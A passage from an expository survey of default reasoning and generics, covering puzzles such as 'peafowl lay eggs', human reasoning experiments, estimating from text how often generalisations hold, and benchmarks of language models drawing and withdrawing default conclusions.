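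Sentences about peafowl raise a harder problem. "Peafowl lay eggs" and "peafowl have magnificent tails" both sound true, but only females lay eggs and only males have the tail. If both sentences mean "normally", the And rule gives "peafowl normally lay eggs and have magnificent tails". If no possible bird has both traits, there can be no most normal peafowl situations. But smoothness requires there to be most normal peafowl situations if there are any at all, so these assumptions imply that peafowl are impossible.

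The statistical reading has a similar problem, because two properties can't each belong to more than half of a kind if no individual has both. Nickel (2008), in *Generics and the ways of normality*, uses "elephants live in Africa and Asia" to argue against accounts based on majorities. Cohen can avoid the problem for peafowl by using different alternatives for each sentence, counting only egg-laying females for the first and only adult males for the second. This is less convincing for elephants, since Africa and Asia seem to be alternatives to each other.

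Defenders of normality have at least three replies.

On Nickel's approach, there is more than one way to be normal, and a generic can be true if all members that are normal in one particular way have the property. One normal way for an elephant to live is in Africa, and another is in Asia. The And rule then applies only when both premises concern the same way of being normal. The approach handles elephants and peafowl well, but it has to explain why being female isn't one of the normal ways to be a duck. Nickel connects generics to the features we focus on in inquiry. Perhaps "they lay eggs" answers a question about how ducks reproduce, while "they are female" doesn't answer any similar question about ducks as a kind.

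"Elephants live in Africa and Asia" could mean that normal elephants, taken together, live in the two places. "The students come from France and Spain" is similar, since it doesn't mean that each student comes from both countries. This reading explains the combined sentence but not why people also accept "elephants live in Africa" and "elephants live in Asia" separately.

The And rule applies to statements with "normally", not to bare generics. "Peafowl normally have magnificent tails" sounds wrong to anyone who remembers that the females don't, so the rule lacks one of its premises. This seems the best reply for a designer who writes each default by hand. It creates a problem for Delgrande, who defended the normality reading as an account of what "birds fly" means.

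### Whether people draw the conclusions logicians expect

Logicians usually test their systems against their own sense of what follows. The psychologist Renée Elio and Pelletier argue that logicians should study ordinary people's judgments instead. In their view, default reasoning has no external standard of correctness, so what people in general conclude determines what is correct. Ford (2005), in *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, agrees that researchers should study people's judgments but doubts that those judgments should determine what is correct.

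An experiment by Ford and Billington used invented plants and animals, so that participants couldn't simply remember the answers. Nineteen students considered problems such as these:

- All members of the plant species zillo are small. Small plant species usually grow in deserts. Garffi is a zillo. All 19 concluded that Garffi probably grows in a desert.
- Trendors are usually green animals. Green animals usually live on cliffs. Stordy is a trendor. Seventeen concluded that Stordy probably lives on a cliff.

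Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's six rules support neither conclusion. The first conclusion requires applying a default to a subclass, like the step from birds to white birds. The second requires chaining two defaults, like the step from dropouts to adults to employment. Rational closure gives both conclusions, so it matches the students better than the six rules do in these simple problems. The students might still have resisted the conclusion about dropouts because, unlike trendors, dropouts are something they know about.

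People did much worse when defaults conflicted. In problems with the same structure as the penguin example, only 7 of 19 students in one study and 2 of 12 in another gave the answer that specificity requires. Some would not draw any conclusion. Others counted the arguments on each side, preferred the shorter or the longer chain, or trusted the argument that contained the word "all". Logicians who find the answer about penguins obvious may therefore be relying partly on what they already know about penguins.

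Ford found that success depended on seeing why one argument is weaker. Suppose that all of Jim's friends are Tom's friends, and Tom's friends are usually Fred's friends. Possibly *none* of Jim's friends are Fred's friends, because Tom may have many other friends. In the same way, "all penguins are birds" and "birds usually fly" can both be true even if no penguin flies. In one study, 4 of 17 undergraduates and 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics correctly answered both this type of question and a related one. The people who did so also tended to choose the more specific default.

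These samples are small, but they are evidence against using the majority's answers to decide which conclusions a program should draw. A program that copied them would often fail to conclude that a penguin doesn't fly, and some of the students' reasons were mistaken. Specificity looks more like a principle that people accept once they understand the problem than one they follow automatically.

Elio and Pelletier found that people who know one object is an exception are more likely to think that a similar object is an exception too. Formal systems might usefully copy this habit. In Reiter's default logic and in rational closure, learning that Polly can't fly doesn't affect the conclusion that Tweety can. But if both birds were on the same beach after an oil spill, Polly's condition is a good reason to be less sure that Tweety can fly.

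### Exceptions, errors and counterexamples

When an individual doesn't fit a generalisation, it need not be an exception. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, in *Know your exceptions*, distinguish three situations:

| Situation | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Buses and trains are supposedly the only ways to get to the school, but Bob drives there. | the generalisation |
| Error | Students have unique ID numbers, but Alice's record shows a number that isn't unique. | the information about the individual |
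| Exception | Students have no salary, but Eve is a PhD student with a bursary. | nothing |

They also give four reasons why a generalisation may have exceptions. Our knowledge may be *incomplete*, so we can't explain every case. It may be *uncertain*, because our evidence supports the generalisation without fully establishing it. It may be *vague*, so we can't say exactly where the generalisation applies. Or we may have *simplified* the generalisation because a precise version would be too complicated. These reasons can overlap.

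An individual is an exception only relative to a generalisation. Penguins are exceptions to "birds fly", and cuckoos are exceptions to "birds build nests". A single label for abnormal birds would therefore be too crude, because a cuckoo that doesn't build a nest can still fly. Sacco and colleagues also require an exception to be an individual we would have expected to fit the generalisation, so a dog that can't fly isn't an exception to "birds fly". By the same standard, a male duck doesn't seem to be an exception to "ducks lay eggs", at least for someone who knows he is male.

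Sacco and colleagues define an exception as an individual that we can justifiably exclude from a generalisation without contradiction, where what justifies the exclusion depends on the logic. In circumscription, the individual must be abnormal, and the logic marks it as such. In default logic, an exception is an individual for which the rule's conclusion would conflict with what the reasoner knows. Default logic doesn't mark exceptions, so a program has to search for individuals that meet a rule's prerequisite but not its justification.

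We can't use the definition to decide which generalisations to keep. People treat a left-handed Canadian as a counterexample to "Canadians are right-handed" and a flightless penguin as an exception to "birds fly", but only because they have already rejected the first sentence and accepted the second. If a knowledge base contains "birds typically fly" and a record of a robin that doesn't fly, the designer still has to decide whether to correct the record, drop the default or keep both.

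## Estimating from text how often a generalisation holds

A designer can check a few hundred defaults by hand, but for a knowledge base with millions, a program has to estimate how often each generalisation holds, usually from text. In one version of the task, the program fills the gap in a sentence such as "rhinoceroses ___ have fur" with "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never".

### What writers leave out

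The obvious method is to count how often texts describe rhinoceroses as furry. Its main problem is *reporting bias*, the tendency of people to write about what is unusual and leave out what readers already know. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme studied this bias in 2013, and *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two of their examples. Grass is typically green, but writers seldom mention it. Motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news reports mention plane crashes far more often.

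According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), texts overrepresent unlikely events and underrepresent likely ones, while impossible events hardly appear. Counting mentions should therefore work better for identifying what never happens than for distinguishing "rarely" from "often".

Colour is a convenient test because people can say what colour things usually are. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared such judgments with word counts from Google Books and Wikipedia. Language models, which learn to predict missing or upcoming words in text, can pick up the same reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues note that earlier studies repeatedly found that small models exaggerate it. They asked much larger models for the typical colours of objects, and the results suggested that greater size overcomes some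 of the bias, at least where it comes from which words tend to occur near each other.

### From "may have" to "all or most have"

In the long-running Cyc project, knowledge engineers wrote everyday knowledge by hand. Gordon and Schubert (2010), in *Quantificational Sharpening of Commonsense Knowledge*, guessed that all such hand-written knowledge was still about a hundred times too small. They started instead from a program called KNEXT, which extracts vague statements from text. If a text mentions "a branch of an elm tree", KNEXT records that an elm tree may have a branch. This is too weak to tell us anything about a particular elm, so Gordon and Schubert *sharpen* it by adding one quantifier over individuals and another over occasions:

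| Vague statement | Sharpened statement |
|---|---|
| A person may have a head. | All or most people permanently have a head. |
| A person may use a mobile phone. | All or most people occasionally use a mobile phone. |
| A person may have a dog. | Many people own a dog at some time. |

The choice of quantifiers depends mainly on the kinds of word involved. WordNet, a database of word meanings, classifies heads as body parts, so the program interprets "have" as "have as a part" and chooses strong quantifiers. Leaves aren't permanent parts, so someone has to list them as an exception to "permanently". Actions usually get "occasionally", but dying doesn't, because it happens only once.

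Word categories alone can't show how common a possession is. Most men have shoes and few have a yacht, although both are things a man can own. Gordon and Schubert therefore use *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often two expressions occur together with how often they would by chance. This reintroduces reporting bias, since a yacht is more worth mentioning than a pair of shoes. The measure also seems closer to cue validity than to prevalence, because it is high for distinctive properties.

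The program could sharpen 435 of 1,500 randomly chosen vague statements. Gordon and Schubert themselves rated 200 of the results from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their average ratings for whether each result was a reasonable general claim were 3.01 and 2.73, close to the middle of the scale. For the claims they accepted, they mostly agreed that the quantifiers were strong enough, with averages of 1.66 and 1.71. Many of the poor ratings were due to the statements KNEXT had supplied. When crowd workers had already approved the vague version, 36% of the ratings for the sharpened one were a 1, compared with 21% overall.

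Gordon and Schubert preferred quantifiers to default rules. Besides the problem of checking consistency, a default rule that dogs are friendly can't serve as a premise to show that many dogs are friendly, and is hard to adapt to "occasionally". Quantified statements also allow rough arithmetic. Each quantifier has a minimum share:

| Virtually all | Most | Very many | Many | Quite many | Fairly many |
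|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 72% | 60% | 50% | 35% | 25% |

We chain two statements by multiplying their shares. If virtually all As are Bs and virtually all Bs are Cs, the result is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, so most As are Cs. Chaining two "most" statements gives 0.52, or "many".

This arithmetic assumes that the As are no different from other Bs. All goldfish are pets and virtually all pets are harmless, so virtually all goldfish are harmless, provided goldfish are not unusual pets. The same reasoning fails for penguins, which are all birds but cannot fly, even though most birds can. Gordon and Schubert accept such conclusions only when nothing suggests an exception, so combining generalisations this way is a kind of default reasoning.

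### Scoring adverbs and counting mentions

Writers sometimes state how general a claim is, and a program can use this to estimate how often the claim holds. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents*, built Ascent++, a knowledge base of about two million statements drawn from 365 million web pages. Each statement has a score for *typicality*, which measures how far it applies to individual members of a kind, and one for *saliency*, which measures how readily it comes to mind. For example, sleeping on most nights is typical of elephants but not salient, while carrying tourists is salient even though few elephants do it.

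The typicality score starts from the adverbs in the source sentences:

| Adverb | Score |
|---|---|
| always | 1.0 |
| typically, mostly, mainly | 0.9 |
| usually, normally, frequently | 0.8 |
| often | 0.6 |
| sometimes | 0.4 |
| occasionally | 0.3 |
| rarely | 0.1 |

Quantifiers such as "all" (1.0), "most" (0.9) and "no" (0.0) also have scores, and a sentence with neither a quantifier nor a frequency adverb counts as 0.5. The program groups sentences with the same meaning and averages their scores. "Typically" and "normally" are scored only as frequencies, so the scale doesn't distinguish what is normal from what happens often.

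Nguyen and colleagues then fitted a formula to 500 examples that they had labelled by hand:

Typicality = 0.324M + 0.428F + 0.088N

M is the average adverb score. F measures how often the statement occurs, on a logarithmic scale from 0 for the least frequent statement about the subject to 1 for the most frequent. If the least frequent statement occurs 3 times and the most frequent occurs 3,000 times, a statement that occurs 95 times has an F of about 0.5. N is 1 if the source sentences are emotionally neutral and 0 otherwise, which lowers the score of sensational claims.

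The formula gives more weight to mentions than to adverbs. Take two neutral statements:

- *Writers always say "always", but this is the least frequent statement about its subject.* The score is 0.324 + 0 + 0.088 = 0.41.
- *Writers always say "rarely", and this is the most frequent statement about its subject.* The score is 0.032 + 0.428 + 0.088 = 0.55.

The second statement gets the higher typicality score, although every writer who mentions it says it rarely holds. Such cases must be unusual, because most sentences probably have no adverb. But the example shows how much reporting bias can still affect the score, since the neutrality term can change it by at most 0.088.

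Crowd workers judged 88.4% of a sample of Ascent++ statements to be typical. The figure was 96.0% for ConceptNet, a smaller knowledge base built largely by volunteers, and between 51.4% and 92.0% for four others that programs had extracted from text. But "typical" covered both "always/often" and "sometimes/likely" answers, so the Ascent++ figure shows that most of its statements are at least sometimes true, but not whether the scores can separate "always" from "sometimes".

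### The Always-Never test

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, put the gap-filling task to language models. They had noticed that RoBERTa, a leading model of the time, completed "cats usually drink" with "coffee", a drink that comes up often in the texts it had learned from. Their Always-Never test has 1,300 sentences made from templates such as "[food] is ___ part of a [animal]'s diet". Crowd workers supplied the correct adverb for each. Talmor and colleagues used 1,000 sentences for training and 300 for testing:

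| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 20% |
| Giving the most common answer every time | 35.5% |
| Five language models without training on the task | 10–22% |
| The same models after training on the task | 53–57% |
| A simple program with no language model, after the same training | 56% |
| Two of the researchers | 91% |

Training on the task helped the models, but it helped the simple program just as much, so what the models had already learned from text contributed little.

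Even after training, the models chose "often" or "rarely" in fewer than 1% of cases, although these were the correct answers for 19% of the training sentences. This may be partly because "sometimes" was correct for about a third of the sentences and "often" for only 7%, so a program that can't tell them apart will score better by choosing "sometimes". A knowledge base built this way would still lose the middle of the scale, where most defaults belong.

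Talmor and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may explain why models get the rhinoceros sentence wrong, since writers have little reason to mention that an animal lacks fur. They cite research in which blind people showed a similar bias, which suggests that the models lack visual experience of the animal. The official answer, "never", is also questionable, because the Sumatran rhinoceros is noticeably hairy.

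Models of that generation did only a little better with typical *members* of a kind. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) measured the probability that models gave to "bird" after "a robin is a" or "a penguin is a", and likewise for 565 items in ten categories. The correlations with people's ratings of how good an example each item was ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. A program that only counted sequences of up to five words did about as well as some of the models.

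### Telling "rarely" from "never"

If impossible events hardly appear in text, models should at least find them less probable than unusual ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

- *doctor*, which is typical
- *patient*, which is unusual but possible, and related to the context
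- *guest*, which is unusual but possible, and unrelated to the context
- *medication*, which is impossible but related to the context
- *stamp*, which is impossible and unrelated to the context

The models did well when the choice was between "doctor" and "stamp", but when it was between a word like "guest" and one like "medication", every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The same happened in Mandarin. None of the ten models in one family, the largest with nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, beat chance on this comparison at any stage of training. The probabilities seem to depend heavily on how closely a word is related to its context.

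In all the impossible sentences, a lifeless thing does what only a person or animal can do, so other kinds of impossibility might give different results. Michaelov and colleagues also measured sentence probabilities in models trained only to continue text, and a model might still answer correctly if asked whether medication can discover a cure. Even so, the result is a reason not to interpret a low probability as "never", since the event may just be rare or rarely written about.

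### Which quantifier fits a generic

Probabilities may be more useful for comparing versions of the same sentence. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, use them to find the quantifier that best fits a generic. Take "tigers have stripes". They put "all", "most" or "some" in front of it and see which version makes "stripes" easiest to predict. If the property consists of the words t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>n</sub>, the score for a quantifier q is:

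H(q) = −(1/n) Σ log p(t<sub>i</sub> | q and all the words before t<sub>i</sub>)

The quantifier with the lowest score fits best. Suppose a model gives "stripes" a probability of 0.30 after "all tigers have", 0.20 after "most tigers have" and 0.05 after "some tigers have". The scores, which are the negative natural logs of these probabilities, are about 1.2, 1.6 and 3.0, so "all" fits best.

They applied this method to ConGen, their collection of 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit comments, each with its surrounding text. To check the method, they removed the quantifier from sentences that had one, and it chose the original more often than any other quantifier. For the generics, "all" and "most" each fitted best about 40% of the time and "some" about 18%. They take the 18% as the first estimate of how often people use generics about a minority, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria".

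That estimate may be too high. One of their examples of a generic that fits "some" is "ocean currents carry water over long distances", which doesn't seem to be about a minority of currents. The method finds the quantifier after which a property is most predictable, and this depends on how people write as well as on how many members have the property. Still, the quantifier is related to prevalence. When Abassy and colleagues repeated the procedure with six other models, the generics that fitted "all" had the highest average prevalence and those that fitted "some" had the lowest, for all but one of the models.

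Even the best of three quantifiers may not mean the same as the generic. *MGen* (2025) describes the standard view in linguistics as being that a generic contains an unpronounced operator that works like an adverb of quantification. Leslie instead holds that generics express a more basic kind of generalisation, which doesn't quantify. Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026) support Leslie's view in *Generics are not quantificational*. They use language models to argue that generics and their quantified counterparts behave differently in text, and that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning.

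The lack of a single substitute would not be conclusive on its own, because on another theory the unpronounced operator picks out different generalisations in different contexts, so we wouldn't expect one quantifier to fit them all. Either way, the argument is about bare generics, not sentences with "typically".

### What share counts as "most"

To interpret "most" in a text, a program needs an estimate of the share the writer had in mind. In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) showed pictures of 100 black squares and white circles to 240 people and five multimodal models. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, then estimated the share of squares. These estimates help separate mistakes about number from differences in how the words are used. The study covered six languages.

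People's use of "most" peaked when they judged the share to be between 91% and 100%. Its use peaked between 51% and 70% for the two models that reason before answering, and between 51% and 60% for the three that answer directly. For "many", the middle half of people's uses fell between 40% and 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for the reasoning models.

The reasoning models' choices fit the textbook definition of "most" as "more than half" quite well. People seem to reserve the word for larger shares, perhaps because a speaker who says "most" for 55% could easily mislead. The options also didn't include "all" or "almost all", so people had no stronger word for 95%. GPT-4o, one of the direct-answer models, used "most" for almost every share, including shares well below half.

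A program that takes "most" to mean just over half may therefore underestimate the proportion people mean in many of their claims. The difference matters for defaults, because a rule that holds in 55% of cases is wrong nearly half the time.

### What language models' judgments depend on

Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models the same questions about acceptability, prevalence and cue validity that Ryu and colleagues had asked people. Six were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four were larger models that answer directly, and two were recent reasoning models. The test sentences were Ryu and colleagues' 84 generics and 732 from ConGen, which have no human ratings.

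On the 64 generics that describe a feature, individual models' prevalence estimates correlated with people's estimates at between 0.38 and 0.85. The two reasoning models were among the closest, at 0.84 and 0.85. But people's estimates can be far off, as with the share of mosquitoes that carry malaria, so a model that closely matches them could be just as wrong.

The models' acceptability ratings depended on prevalence and cue validity, much as people's do. Prevalence also tended to matter less when cue validity was high, though this effect was weaker than in people. Across 48 analyses, 43 estimates were in the same direction as in people. Only 14 of those were statistically significant, but no significant estimate was in the opposite direction. Averaging ratings over several models made the pattern clearer, which suggests that noise in single answers hides some of it.

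These two factors explained only 3–42% of the variation in each model's ratings of the 64 generics, against 55% for people. Abassy and colleagues therefore added four more:

- *Characteristicness.* This raised acceptability in eleven of the twelve models. It helps to explain why most of the larger models reject "Canadians are right-handed" despite its high prevalence.
- *Strikingness.* All the models rated carrying malaria and similar properties as alarming or noteworthy, but this had almost no effect on whether they accepted the generic. Nor did it matter more for rare properties, as Leslie's account predicts.
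- *Factuality*, or whether the model judges the sentence to be accurate. This had the largest effect in almost every model.
- *Overreach*, or whether the sentence claims more than the facts support. It usually lowered acceptability, but less strongly.

The last two factors, factuality and overreach, came from the small models' explanations of their ratings, which often gave as a reason a sentence's accuracy or its failure to hold for *all* members of a kind. These two factors also accounted for nearly everything the other four explained. Abassy and colleagues conclude that the human factors affect acceptability largely by influencing whether a sentence is judged true.

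It isn't clear how much this explains, because whether "mosquitoes carry malaria" is accurate depends on what the generic means, which prevalence and the other factors were supposed to explain. Accepting a sentence and rating it accurate aren't identical judgments, though, since models rejected up to a quarter of the sentences they rated accurate. Models were also stricter than people about some sentences. Almost every model rejected "ducks are female" and "lions are male", while people were nearly neutral about both.

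Correlations between ratings can't show that a model uses a factor to reach its judgment, so Abassy and colleagues also intervened inside the six small models. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The experiment had three steps:

1. Record the hidden states while the model processes questions about a factor, such as prevalence.
2. Find the direction in which the hidden state moves as the model's rating of that factor rises and its ratings of the other five stay the same.
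3. Shift the hidden state in that direction while the model processes the question about acceptability, and measure the change in its rating.

A shift of fixed size may be larger than any natural difference between sentences. In a second experiment, they therefore gave sentences with low ratings on a factor the position of sentences with high ratings, and the reverse. The table gives the lowest and highest effects among the six models, in points on the scale from −3 to +3:

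| Direction | Effect of a fixed shift | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.59 to 2.50 | 0.05 to 1.79 |
| Prevalence | 0.47 to 1.82 | 0.11 to 0.72 |
| Cue validity | 0.30 to 1.81 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Characteristicness | 0.18 to 1.52 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Strikingness | 0.22 to 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Overreach | −0.88 to −0.11 | −0.58 to 0.00 |
| Random | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

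Shifting towards overreach lowered acceptability in every model. If the overreach direction merely encoded "give a high number", the shift would have raised acceptability, because models rated both on the same scale. Shifting towards strikingness had a clear effect only when the shift was much larger than the differences between real sentences, which fits the small role of strikingness in the models' answers.

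These experiments are good evidence that prevalence affects whether a small model accepts a generic, but they assume that a single direction represents each factor, and the larger models may work differently. They also show that acceptance is a poor measure of frequency, because cue validity and characteristicness can change it while prevalence stays the same. Asking a model what share of ducks lay eggs is therefore a better way to estimate that share than asking whether "ducks lay eggs" is acceptable.

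## How language models draw and withdraw default conclusions

A language model may give a roughly correct estimate of how many birds fly and still fail to conclude by default that Tweety the bird flies, or to withdraw that conclusion when it should. Researchers test this by giving a model a few generalisations and facts and asking what follows from them.

### Drawing the conclusion

Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked 28 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether one can reasonably infer "David has a tail" from "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". The questions covered 20 patterns of default reasoning, with 20 examples of each. The patterns included the step from birds to white birds, the penguin example and the Nixon diamond. Several others tested irrelevant information, such as learning that whales swim, which shouldn't affect a conclusion about Tweety.

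A model might answer a question about dogs from memory, so the test included matching questions about invented kinds, with statements such as "zarpies live in the ocean". The models' answers to the two versions correlated at 0.95 on average, which suggests that they responded to the pattern more than to what they knew about dogs.

On the 15 patterns that logicians dispute least, Claude 3 Opus answered 96.5% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%. Three versions of GPT-4 scored between 91% and 94%. All 28 models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so these results don't show what current models can do.

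The eleven models in the middle of the table scored between 78% and 89%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because "yes" is the correct answer for 12 of the 15 patterns, so always answering "yes" would score about 80%.

A further comparison suggests that some models were indeed too ready to say "yes". Kirkpatrick and Sterken kept the premises the same but asked whether the conclusion *deductively follows*. It doesn't, because "dogs have a tail" allows exceptions. It does follow if the premise is "all dogs have a tail". For the simplest pattern, the 28 models' average scores were:

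| Premise | Question | Correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have a tail | Can we reasonably infer it? | yes | 80% |
| Dogs have a tail | Does it deductively follow? | no | 25% |
| All dogs have a tail | Does it deductively follow? | yes | 75% |

Models that did well on the default question tended to do badly on the deductive one. They may have treated the generic as a universal statement, or failed to distinguish what one may infer from what must be true. Either mistake is harmless if David is an ordinary dog. The models did better, averaging 87%, when the premises included a statement that the individual lacked the property, but they could have done this by simply repeating the last premise.

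Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Among models that had scored above 75%, this lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, though one version of Llama 2 lost 42 points and one version of GPT-4o gained 17. In the wrong answers that Kirkpatrick and Sterken read, models treated exceptions as counterexamples, accepted only deductive logic, rejected a generic because it might not hold often enough, or reasoned sensibly and then gave the opposite answer. Newer models trained to reason before answering may not show this loss, since such reasoning usually helps in later tests.

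### Withdrawing it

Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite Leidinger and colleagues (2024), among others, as finding that models' reasoning with generics is only partly nonmonotonic. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's own questions present all the facts at once, so a model never has to withdraw an answer it has already given.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, test this with conversations that a program generates. The program builds a network of defaults, much like an inheritance network, and reveals it piece by piece. The conversations use invented words such as "Kitylu", but with familiar words, one might begin with the information that birds typically fly and that Tweety is a bird. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether Tweety flies, and answers again after each new fact. Some facts support the current conclusion, some defeat it and some are irrelevant. In part of the test, the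 model must also label each fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. The program works out the correct answers by following paths through the network.

Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where a model had just answered "yes". They compared its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. The table shows the difference in percentage points for some of the models:

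| Model | Chains of defaults | Inheritance from class to subclass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning | 67 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |

On chains of defaults, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time when given a defeating fact. Extended reasoning nearly removed this problem for Qwen3-32B, but it isn't always enough, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still had the problem.

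Sadhu and colleagues call the difference confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. A simpler explanation is that models tend to repeat their previous answer, which is still correct after a supporting fact but wrong after a defeating one. GPT-5.1 seems to behave this way. It kept its first answer in 43% of the conversations about chains of defaults in which the correct answer changed, and in the inheritance problems it wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts.

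Several models correctly labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the defeating facts correctly, but gave the right answer about the conclusion in only 20% of the same cases. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85% and 15%. The two answers can be consistent if a model treats the defaults as statistics, because a fact can make it less likely that Tweety flies without making it unlikely. Keeping the conclusion would still be a mistake here, because these facts defeat it completely.

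The labels also depended on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of a fact before asking about the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B recognised 26% of weakening facts, down from 97%. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a model understands how the new fact bears on the conclusion.

### Keeping a conclusion that still has support

A reasoner can also withdraw too many conclusions. Suppose Zoe believes that Tweety flies because a neighbour told her so, and she also knows that Tweety is a bird. If the neighbour takes the statement back, Zoe should still expect Tweety to fly.

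In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten open-weight models problems with this structure. In the simplest, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The next message withdraws B's priority. The answer should stay the same if B also has the highest score and change otherwise.

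Every model answered the original question correctly. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Writing a short explanation before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5%. Some of these explanations treated a candidate that had lost priority as disqualified, which confuses removing a statement with adding its negation.

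The same tendency appeared in two sets of logic problems. But in a set of simple stories whose facts change over time, models did slightly worse when the answer should change. Asking models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on answers that should stay the same by only about 3 points on average. Training on similar problems helped much more, but the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of problem.

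Models were too slow to change their answers in Sadhu and colleagues' test and usually too quick in Park and colleagues' test. Perhaps they respond to the wording of the new message, since an instruction to withdraw something suggests that the answer should change, while one more fact about a Kitylu does not. This is only a guess, because the two tests mostly used different models. But neither result is what we would expect from a model that works out afresh what follows from its current information.

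### Writing the rule for exceptions

In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) asks models to work out a general rule for the exceptions to a default, using the abnormality predicate from circumscription. Each problem gives a default for objects that are not abnormal and several situations of 9 to 12 objects. Some of the objects break the default. The model must write a single formula that defines "abnormal" and makes the default true in every situation.

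For the default that birds fly, the formula must cover every bird that doesn't fly and as few others as possible. Calling everything abnormal would always work, so Batzoglou also counts how many exceptions a formula creates beyond the minimum needed to repair the default. Each problem limits the properties that the formula may mention. In one example, it can't mention the properties in the default's conclusion, which rules out the circular answer that a bird is abnormal if it doesn't fly.

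Batzoglou tested eleven models on 600 problems between January and March 2026, and then tried each formula on five fresh situations per problem. The table shows how often the formulas worked, and their average length in symbols:

| Model | Situations shown | Fresh situations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 10.8 |
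| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 65.9 |

When GPT-5.4's formulas worked on the situations shown, they created the fewest unnecessary exceptions, about 0.4 per situation compared with 1.05 for Claude Opus 4.6. They achieved this by being very long. A long formula can pick out exactly the objects that don't fit, much as a rule about birds could exclude "a penguin, or a brown bird next to a pond, or a bird with two chicks". Such a rule fits the birds already seen but not new ones. Across models, formulas no longer than the one used to generate the problem also worked on new situations 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer formulas.

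The fresh situations weren't harder, since they came from the same generator and left out the extra situations that Batzoglou had added to each problem to prevent shortcuts. The instructions also told the models that their formulas would be tested on new situations. But the problems are artificial because the properties are meaningless letters. A person looking for exceptions to "birds fly" knows that species and injuries matter and ponds don't, and a model could use the same knowledge if the problems were about real birds.

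*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) adds the question of how far an exception should extend. If one penguin doesn't fly, the useful exception covers all penguins. An exception for that penguin alone would allow the same mistake about the next one, and an exception for all birds would remove the default. The released tasks, built from a database of gene functions, don't yet test this. An exception for the single observed case is enough, so a simple program solves all 336 tasks, as do GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. A planned version will include further cases that the exception must cover or leave alone.

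The other four models' scores need careful interpretation because most of their failures came from the form or length of the answer. Of 1,054 failures, 652 broke the rules for the form of the answer, 366 ran into the length limit, and only 36 were usable answers that failed to produce the required change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks with one style of prompt and all 336 with the other.

### Longer arguments and the effect of training

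New information can also restore a conclusion that a reasoner has withdrawn. Tweety is a bird, which is a reason to think that Tweety flies. A visitor reports that Tweety is a penguin, which defeats that reason. If the visitor then turns out to call every black-and-white bird a penguin, the report is no longer good evidence that Tweety is one, and the reasoner can again conclude that Tweety flies.

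*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests models on networks of such arguments, written in the formal language ASPIC+. It has 1,440 problems of twelve kinds. In some, the model analyses a network, for example by saying which claims stand or which would change after new information. In others, it must add something, such as a rule or a preference, to make a particular claim stand or fall. A program checks every answer.

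A model solves a problem only if its whole answer is correct. Scores ranged from zero for the smallest model to 82.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 62.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0%. Deveci and colleagues didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Many wrong answers were mostly correct. When DeepSeek had to judge several claims in one network, it earned 90% of the available partial credit but got everything right only 34% of the time. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88% on the simplest third of the problems to 77% on the most complex third.

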